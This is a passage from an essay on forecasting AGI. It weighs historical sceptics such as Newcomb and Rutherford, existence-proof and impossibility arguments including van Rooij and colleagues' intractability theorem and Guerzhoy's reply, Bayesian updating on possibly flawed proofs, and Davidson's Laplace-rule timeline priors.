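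People have also looked for reasons why AGI cannot be built, and a forecaster has to count a failure to find one. Suppose that if no workable design existed, there would be a 30% chance that somebody would have proved it by now. The absence of a proof is then 70% likely if no design exists and certain if one does, because there would be no valid proof to find. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.43 in favor of a design existing. If the two failures are otherwise independent, the probability that a design exists rises from 68% back up to 75%. A 47.5% chance of finding a proof would have returned it to 80%. Hanson's exception for green goblins doesn't apply, because mathematicians and physicists sometimes do prove that a kind of machine is impossible.

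All of these figures are invented, and the ones that matter most are the hardest to estimate. Dawid and colleagues suggest that scientists could base their prior for the number of alternatives to a new theory on similar theories that have already been tested. The nearest equivalent for designs is the record of other long searches for a machine, some of which succeeded.

### Newcomb on powered flight

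Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, argued against flying machines in two magazine articles shortly before the Wright brothers flew. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he rejected the popular argument that nothing is impossible because so many wonders have come true, which he thought was a poor inference about "a wonder long sought and never found". He put the point more strongly in a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, which was originally the second article. There he wrote that, as an almost universal rule, people have solved problems that defeated their predecessors only by discovering some agency their predecessors had not conceived of.

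This is an argument from a failed search, and it had some force because people had wanted to fly for thousands of years. But Newcomb overestimated how good the search had been. He pictured a machine of steel, cloth and wire driven by steam or electricity. Most earlier inventors had no engine that was both light and powerful, so they would probably have failed even though a workable design existed. The Wrights used a petrol engine, which was already familiar from motor cars. Newcomb also read too much into one case. The inventor Hiram Maxim had built a machine that could lift itself off its track but apparently never followed up the experiment, and Newcomb took this as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. Maxim might have stopped for other reasons, such as the expense.

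Newcomb had a second argument, from physics. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. A machine small enough to fit in a watch-case might carry a button around the room, but enlarging it would make it less efficient, and he doubted that any machine large enough to carry a person would fly. He pointed out that the largest flying birds weigh much less than a man, and that the condor is said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal.

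The geometry is correct, but it applies only to enlarged copies of the same design, and an inventor can change the design. Alexander Graham Bell had already made this objection, suggesting a structure equivalent to many small machines joined together. Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true" and asked only how anyone would combine their forces. He also described a machine with two sets of horizontal sails turning in opposite directions, a layout some helicopters now use, and wondered why more people had not tried it. Newcomb had shown that one way of making a large flying machine would fail, and he treated this as a reason to doubt all the others.

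Newcomb allowed that the twentieth century might discover new natural forces that would make flight possible. He denied only that a practical machine could be built from "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force". But he thought he had proved this about as fully as anyone can prove a fact about the physical world, which was a far stronger claim than a failed search and a rule about scale models could support. Today in Science History dates the second article to October 22, 1903. The Wrights made their first powered flight on December 17 that year. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* asked what Newcomb would have said about a journey between those cities in a machine that had required no new force or material.

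### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, argues that this remark, often quoted as a blunder, was perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms with a new accelerator. A single reaction could release much more energy than the proton had carried, but on average the method used more energy than it produced. He was right about that, and proton beams of that kind are still not a practical way to generate power.

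Newspapers broadened the claim. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a cable in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported that experiments had proved hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, although the experiments had shown only that one method was inefficient.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of another method. The positive charge of a nucleus repels protons, but neutrons have no charge and can enter easily. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron split and released two, each of those could split another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself. After 80 doublings there would be more than a million billion billion neutrons. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he had the idea on the day he read the report. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told the story in two versions, so the exact date is uncertain.

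Physicists had discovered the neutron only in 1932. By September 1933 they had barely started looking for a way to use neutrons to release nuclear energy, so their failure to find one was almost no evidence that none existed. Even so, nobody knew how to release the energy. Szilard had thought of a mechanism but didn't know of an element that would work. Bernstein (1987) points out in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission and nine years before the first self-sustaining reaction.

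Some doubters left more room for error than Newcomb had. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Enrico Fermi first dismissed the idea as "Nuts!" when Szilard was trying to interest other physicists in chain reactions. Asked to explain, Fermi said that it was a remote possibility, and then that "remote" meant 10%. A person who starts at 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to reach 90%, while one who starts at one in a thousand needs a ratio of about 9,000. Fermi went on to lead the team that achieved the first chain reaction in 1942, so his initial estimate of 10% evidently did not stop him from taking the idea seriously.

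It isn't clear what Rutherford believed. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock atomic energy and discouraged the idea because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's theory is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public whether he was hiding his opinion or was simply sceptical. If Jenkin is right, "moonshine" wasn't an honest forecast and doesn't belong on a list of experts' mistaken ones.

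### Perpetual motion and known barriers

Sceptics about perpetual motion were right. Inventors spent centuries trying to build a machine that would do useful work for ever without a source of energy. In 1720, during the financial speculation of the South Sea Bubble in England, promoters tried to raise a million pounds for a perpetual-motion wheel. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine such machines, several decades before physicists established that energy is never created or destroyed.

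A well-informed person in 1775 could have treated the failures to build a perpetual motion machine as strong evidence that it was impossible. Wheels, weights, magnets and water were cheap, and many people had tried combining them in many ways. Suppose this person started with a 50% probability that a working design was possible, and thought that if it was, there was only a 10% chance that so many inventors would have missed it. The failures would have lowered the probability to about 9%. The law of conservation of energy later reduced it to almost nothing. A machine that produces more energy than it receives would break the law whatever its parts were, so it no longer mattered how many designs inventors had tried or how clever they had been.

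The claim that there is no known way to do something describes only what people have found so far. It is weak evidence if they were badly equipped or had only just started looking, and a single invention can make it false. A known barrier is a reason why every design of a certain kind must fail. It can be much stronger evidence, but only if the reason is sound and covers every design that people could try. Conservation of energy covers every machine, whereas Newcomb's rule about size was sound but covered only scaled copies of one design, and Rutherford's calculation covered only a particular way of bombarding atoms.

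The two kinds of evidence overlap somewhat, because a long run of varied failures can suggest that a general law is at work. Hermann von Helmholtz took the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point when he set out the conservation of energy in 1847. But physicists had more evidence for the law than failed machines. They could measure how much heat a given amount of work produced, and the law also held in electricity, chemistry and biology.

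Newcomb's favourite comparison for flight was with three problems of ancient geometry, such as constructing a square equal in area to a given circle. Mathematicians tried to solve them for thousands of years before proving that the traditional tools, an unmarked ruler and a compass, could never do it. He asked whether flight might turn out the same way. It was a fair question, but without such a proof, nobody knew whether the search for a way to fly was hopeless, just as nobody had known this about squaring the circle before it was proved impossible.

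### Remembering only the mistaken sceptics

Newcomb's and Rutherford's remarks are familiar because later events made them look foolish. People rarely quote the sceptics who were right, since no event makes their remarks memorable. In 1901 Newcomb complained that if he said the airship was impossible, people would confront him with the names of philosophers who had declared things impossible that later happened. He gave a less familiar example, an expedition to Texas that the US Congress had paid for to find out whether exploding dynamite in the sky would bring rain. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd. Newcomb thought the scientists were right, because moving enough moist air to water a dry region is a task on the same scale as changing the course of the Gulf Stream.

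The effect on a forecaster could be large. Suppose experts dismissed 100 inventions as unworkable, and people eventually built 20 of them. Suppose also that later writers remember 90% of the mistaken dismissals (18 cases) but only 5% of the correct ones (4 cases). The experts were wrong in 82% of the remembered cases (18 of 22), but in only 20% of all cases. Someone who used the famous quotations as a reference class would conclude that inventions dismissed by experts usually get built.

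A selection of failures would mislead in the other direction. Hundreds of inventors attempted perpetual motion, and counting each unsuccessful machine as a separate case makes inventors in general look much less successful. These machines all failed for the same reason, so they provide little evidence about inventions that are consistent with conservation of energy. It is also easy to count a sceptic's prediction that a goal is impossible as correct when only the method the sceptic had in mind has failed. Those who doubted that alchemists could turn mercury into gold by chemistry were right, but physicists have since done it with nuclear reactions, in tiny amounts and at great expense.

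A better reference class would start from a list of things people were trying to build at some date, chosen without looking at what happened next. Newcomb attempted something like this when he observed that a person in 1800 who tried to imagine the coming century's inventions would probably have thought of the flying machine but not of the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. He concluded that progress mostly comes where nobody expects it and that the obvious, long-studied problems tend to stay unsolved. This is a more serious argument than a collection of embarrassing quotations, but anyone using it has to account for searches that are still going on. Newcomb could fairly list flight among the unsolved problems in October 1903, but it was achieved eight weeks later.

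## The brain as an existence proof, and attempts to prove AGI impossible

A working example proves that something is possible even if nobody can explain how it works. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible long before anyone understood it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought natural intelligence gives the same assurance that intelligent machines are possible. In its simplest form, the argument is that people think with their brains and brains are physical systems, so a physical system can think.

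Unlike Leibniz's mill argument, the existence proof doesn't require anyone to see how thinking works. Leibniz denied that brains perceive, but hardly anyone now doubts that they do arithmetic and make plans, and AGI requires only abilities like these.

The brain also rules out one kind of impossibility proof. No law of physics could forbid every physical system with human abilities, as conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion, because people are such systems. Anyone who wants to prove AGI impossible has to find a relevant difference between brains and the things people can build. For flight, Newcomb had pointed out that a man weighs much more than a bird. For AGI, brains already have the required level of ability, so the doubt is whether people can reproduce it by other means.

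### Chalmers on emulation and evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people, gives two arguments that they can. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" for "within centuries". The emulation argument is:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
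3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Philosophers have attacked all three premises. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes. On this reply, AGI remains possible in principle but looks harder to build, since nobody knows how to make such a device. John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour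 alone, which is also how AGI is defined. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that computers can, in principle, simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. But simulating every particle in a brain might take more computing power than people will ever have, so the argument works only if a coarser simulation is good enough. Shulman and Bostrom give figures of about 1,000 operations per second for a very simple model of a neuron and about 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. An even more detailed model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. For a brain with 100 billion neurons, the total runs from about 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ operations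 per second. Copying a brain would also require measuring it in the same detail first.

Chalmers's evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, with the same exceptions.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or intent. Engineers can plan, so it seems they should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers notes that someone could resist this argument by saying that evolution needed either an enormously complex history that people could never duplicate or an enormous amount of luck.

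### Evolution's success as evidence

Shulman and Bostrom divide Chalmers's second premise into two claims. The first is that producing human intelligence cannot have been very hard for evolution, since evolution did it. The second is that a problem that was not very hard for evolution will not be extremely difficult for engineers. The second claim needs independent evidence that engineers are good at solving such problems. But someone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that good could solve problems that evolution almost never solves. Engineers could instead rerun evolution on computers, which would take less ingenuity but vast computing power.

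The fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth does not show how likely evolution is to produce it, because only planets where this happened have anyone to observe the result. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules:

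- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA): given that you exist, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. Shulman and Bostrom use it together with SSA.

They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, you should have thought heads and tails equally likely before you saw the number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. That is a likelihood ratio of 100, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under SIA,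 you should have started out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels out the evidence from the room number, so the probability of heads is 50%.

The two rules also lead to different conclusions about evolution. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life and that it evolves on one in a million. Suppose also that the universe has enough planets for intelligence to appear somewhere in either case.

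| Way of reasoning | How strongly our existence favours "one in ten" | Resulting probability of "one in ten" |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a random planet with life | 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |
| SSA, sampling from evolved intelligent beings | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SIA | 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

Treating Earth as a random planet ignores the selection effect. Accounting for this effect with the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same answer, because there are 100,000 times as many observers if intelligence is common.

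SIA therefore supports the evolutionary argument strongly, perhaps suspiciously so. A follower of SIA should bet heavily against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. If they give any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves, they must also become certain that there are. Some defenders of SIA accept these results, but Shulman and Bostrom think others may reasonably object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world from almost no observation of it.

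SSA has a different problem, because its answers depend on which group of observers one chooses. In the coin example, a person who counts only observers who already know they are in the first ten rooms learns nothing from the room number, so the probability of heads stays at 50% instead of rising to 99%. Since there is no agreed way to choose between the rules, a forecaster might weight them equally and put "one in ten" at about 75%. Anyone who leans towards SSA needs evidence that isn't explained by the selection effect.

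### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Other intelligent animals provide some of this evidence. Human observers could exist only if evolution produced intelligence among our ancestors, but it did not have to produce any elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools. These are cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lines develop the same ability independently, and they count against the idea that getting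 from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal takes extraordinary luck.

Someone could accept this evidence and still think that human intelligence was very hard to evolve. Shulman, in slides on the same subject, suggests that the difficult step might have come later, between the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus and the human level. Alternatively, the wormlike ancestor might have had an unusually good type of nervous system, which later animals all inherited. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which developed in many lines of animals but all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program that beats people is hard to adapt to anything else.

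The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and no other hominin survives. A civilisation would therefore usually find itself alone on its planet even if intelligence evolved quite easily, so the absence of other species at the human level is weaker evidence against easy evolution than it seems.

The timing of evolution also provides evidence, though it is mixed. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, out of the roughly 5.5 billion for which the Earth can support life. There is no obvious reason for the typical time needed to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared here much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so that most planets like ours never produce intelligence and the Earth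 was lucky.

The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and supposed that we hear only from those who succeed. Among the successes, the hard locks all take about equally long on average, whether a lock would normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left after the last lock is about the same again, so a person who had to open many hard locks will usually finish just before the hour is up. In the simplest version of this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If the Earth is 4.5 billion years old and has 1.1 billion habitable years left, the share of successful planets that finish as early as ours is

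(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

This is 52% for three hard steps, about 22% for seven (close to the 21% Hanson calculated), and about 1% for twenty. The Earth's history is therefore evidence against a long series of very unlikely steps, but a few steps could each have been almost impossible.

For an engineer, it matters which evolutionary steps were hard. The origin of life might have been very unlikely, but nobody building a computer has to repeat it. An improbable step in the evolution of brains would be more worrying. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that there has probably been at most one hard step in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. They conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA gives it perhaps moderate support.

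Even much clearer evidence from evolution would not settle whether people can build AGI in practice. A process that took hundreds of millions of years and countless animals could count as easy for evolution and still be beyond any research budget. The brain shows only that a design exists, and people may be unable to copy it or find another. A forecaster could reasonably assign a 99% probability to AGI being possible in principle and 60% to it being buildable.

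### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

The best-known recent attempt to prove that AGI is out of reach is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). In it, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue against the belief that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI soon. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, which means that some algorithm for human-like behaviour exists and AGI is possible in principle. But they claim that nobody can find such an algorithm by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

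They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it. Computers can encode both as strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains those that a human might display in situation *s*. The formal problem, called AI-by-Learning, is:

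- Given: a number *K* and a way of sampling from *D*.
- Task: find a program, no longer than *K*, for an algorithm *A* that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, this chance is 1%. The algorithm has to beat it by a margin ε(*n*), and Dr. Ingenia has to find such an algorithm with probability at least δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be very small, but they must not shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*.

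Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately give their hypothetical engineer an easier task than a real engineer would face. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable algorithm definitely exists, and it may even run quickly. If the problem is intractable under these conditions, they reason, building AGI from real data must be at least as hard.

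A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

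In Perfect-vs-Chance, each sample is a string of *n* zeros and ones with a label that is either 0 or 1. The solver knows that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of length at most *k* predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The proof that AI-by-Learning is at least as hard goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
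2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run *M* on samples from this case to obtain a program, and test the program on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
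5. This procedure is fast and nearly always right. *M* has to find a program that beats chance if a perfect one exists, and cannot find one if nothing beats chance.
6. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so *M* cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is astronomically unlikely to appear within the next few decades, and that existing AI systems are at best "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

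Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted since they wrote. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation with a computer-checked proof in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Van Rooij and colleagues state their theorem in terms of NP-hardness and polynomial time, and it assumes that no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can solve NP-hard problems. The refutation leaves that question open, because a method can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. For example,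 2 to the power of √*n* grows more slowly than any exponential, but when *n* is 10,000 it is about 10³⁰, whereas *n*³ is 10¹².

The refutation bears more on their practical claim that any attempt to reach situations of human-level complexity will consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone never implied this. If the usual belief about NP-hard problems is right, the computing time needed in the hardest cases eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, but it could do so slowly. Showing that it must grow exponentially would have required something like the hypothesis that is now known to be false.

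### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces a more serious problem with the proof to the distribution *D*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The method *M* in step 1 is supposed to learn from human behaviour, yet in step 3 it has to learn from the strings and labels of an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could do the first task well and still fail at the second, in which case the contradiction does not arise.

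Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone who plays chess nearly always makes legal moves, and someone who writes English rarely produces random letters. A learning method can exploit such patterns. If *M* has to work for every distribution, the theorem is correct, but it shows only what computer scientists have known since the 1980s, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is very hard to reverse, are an example.

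Guerzhoy shows the proof's error by replacing AGI with a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify successfully in 2012. The mathematics of the proof stays the same if *D* describes these photographs and their labels instead of situations and human behaviour, so the proof would also show that learning to classify them is intractable. It would show the same about learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey, which is trivial.

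The mistake is to treat a problem as hard in every case because it is hard in the worst case. No known method solves all 3-SAT problems quickly, but many of them are easy. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in every other respect, so the real task must be at least as hard. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works for any distribution, and they did not prove that learning from human data is at least as hard as that.

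Van Rooij and colleagues face a further difficulty because the theorem sets a low standard of success. If it applied to human behaviour, no practical method could do even slightly better than chance once situations became complex. Yet language models choose among tens of thousands of next words and very often pick the one a person wrote. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations, and no single success can refute a theorem about how the computation required grows. But their reading of the theorem implies that machines should fail at tasks where they now clearly succeed.

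Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. It would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including algorithms that are impossible to learn from examples. However, people have limited memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If a machine could see the written steps, the algorithms might be much easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to natural images. Nobody has proved that researchers can't find an equally suitable structure for general intelligence, although they may never find one.

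Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and the theorem's failure is no evidence that it is. Even a repaired theorem wouldn't rule out other routes to AGI. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do, whereas someone emulating a brain would also have information about its inner workings.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023) describes their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They hold that no model can do this well enough, because the brain is a complex system. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

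Rapaport answers that they confuse two meanings of "cannot". They say that modeling complex systems is logically impossible, but most of their evidence is that no existing mathematics can do it. To rule out new mathematics, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg and say that it would take a discovery greater than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus. Both points are forecasts of what people are likely to discover, based on a search that has failed so far. The comparison with perpetual motion implies more than a forecast, since a law of physics forbids every such machine.

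Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of a brain. People drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete understanding of the world, so a machine might too. A weather simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting next month's weather, and a machine could similarly behave as intelligently as a person without predicting what any particular person will do. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that small errors in a model of a complex system grow rapidly. That is a good reason to doubt that a copy of someone's brain would keep behaving exactly like the original, but the copy could still be intelligent, just as two people with similar brains behave differently and are both intelligent.

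### Updating on a proof that may be flawed

Someone who can't follow the mathematics, or who finds both sides partly convincing, still has to decide how much weight to give an apparent proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for scientific reports that put the risk of a catastrophe close to zero. A report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the argument might not be. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

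P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In one example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

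A proof of impossibility is the case where P(*X* | *A*) is zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a proof against AGI is sound, and a 90% probability that AGI is possible, in whichever sense the proof denies, if it isn't. The result is

0 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The forecaster should put the probability that AGI is possible at 63%. This is much lower than 90%, but far above the zero that the proof's conclusion would suggest. If a second proof had an independent 30% chance of being sound, and the forecaster still thought AGI 90% likely to be possible if both proofs failed, the probability would fall to 44%. Two proofs that share a doubtful assumption would lower it by less, because they would tend to fail together.

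The 30% chance that the proof is sound should depend on how plausible AGI seemed beforehand. Suppose the forecaster was 90% confident that AGI is possible. If AGI is impossible, there is a 30% chance that someone finds a sound proof. Whether or not it is possible, there is a 7% chance that someone produces a flawed proof that looks just as good. The overall chance of seeing a sound proof is then 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, against 7% for a flawed one, so a proof that has appeared is 30% likely to be sound. A forecaster who started at 99% would give the same proof only about a 4% chance of being sound and would still be about 95% confident that AGI is possible. A forecaster can reasonably be more suspicious of a proof whose conclusion seems very unlikely, as long as the original confidence had good grounds.

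Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by dividing it into three parts: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For the theorem about Dr. Ingenia, the theory includes the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The model is the claim that the formal problem represents what engineers are trying to do, and the calculations are the steps of the proof. If someone gave these probabilities of 95%, 5% and 99%, the argument would have a 4.7% chance of being sound, which would lower a 90% probability of AGI only to about 86%. The 5% reflects Guerzhoy's objection and may be too high. Checking every line of the proof by computer would not raise it, because the objection is to what *D* stands for.

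The same formula applies to arguments that AGI is possible. Suppose a forecaster is 97% sure that the argument from the brain is sound, and thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is possible in principle if the argument is unsound. The forecaster's probability that AGI is possible in principle is then 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.03, or 98.5%. Most of the forecaster's uncertainty about AGI is therefore about whether people can build it, and when.

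## Davidson's calculation from years of failed attempts

Someone who is confident that AGI is possible in principle can start estimating the probability that it will arrive by a given year by ignoring how AI systems work and counting the years in which people have tried to build AGI and failed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth project, and asks what they could reasonably believe about when AGI will arrive. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what the systems can do.

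Davidson's definition of AGI includes the usual condition about ability, but also requires that the program or programs cost no more than a person doing the same work. He forecasts to the end of 2036 because Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that "transformative" AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by then is about 8%, and other inputs that he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

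### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by attempts gives a poor answer, because it makes you certain of a fourth sunrise after seeing only three. For something that has never happened, such as AGI, the same method always gives a probability of zero.

Laplace supposed instead that each attempt has the same unknown probability *p* of success, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance that the first *n* attempts all fail is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance that the first *n* + 1 attempts all fail is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first shows that, after *n* failures, the next attempt fails with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It therefore succeeds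 with probability

1 / (*n* + 2)

You get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then dividing successes by attempts.

Davidson first applies the rule to AGI with each calendar year as an attempt. Between 1956 and 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

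or about 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Applied to 1956, before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes should have thought this far too high. The forecast for 2036 is also too optimistic, because the rule lowers the probability of AGI only in response to years of failure. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We know even before a building is built that it will probably last much longer than that.

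Laplace understood this limitation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recount that Laplace believed the Earth to be 5,000 years old and calculated a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun would not rise the next day. But he added at once that the figure applied only to someone who knew nothing else about sunrises. Critics who overlooked this caveat objected that the rule gives a 10-year-old child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old man a higher chance, 81/82.

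The rule's answer also depends on how long each attempt lasts. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year attempts, 99% with one-month attempts, and 83% with two-year attempts. The rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance however short it is, so dividing the decade into more attempts raises the probability of success.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated attempts, which he calls trials, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

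- The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance that the first trial produces AGI.
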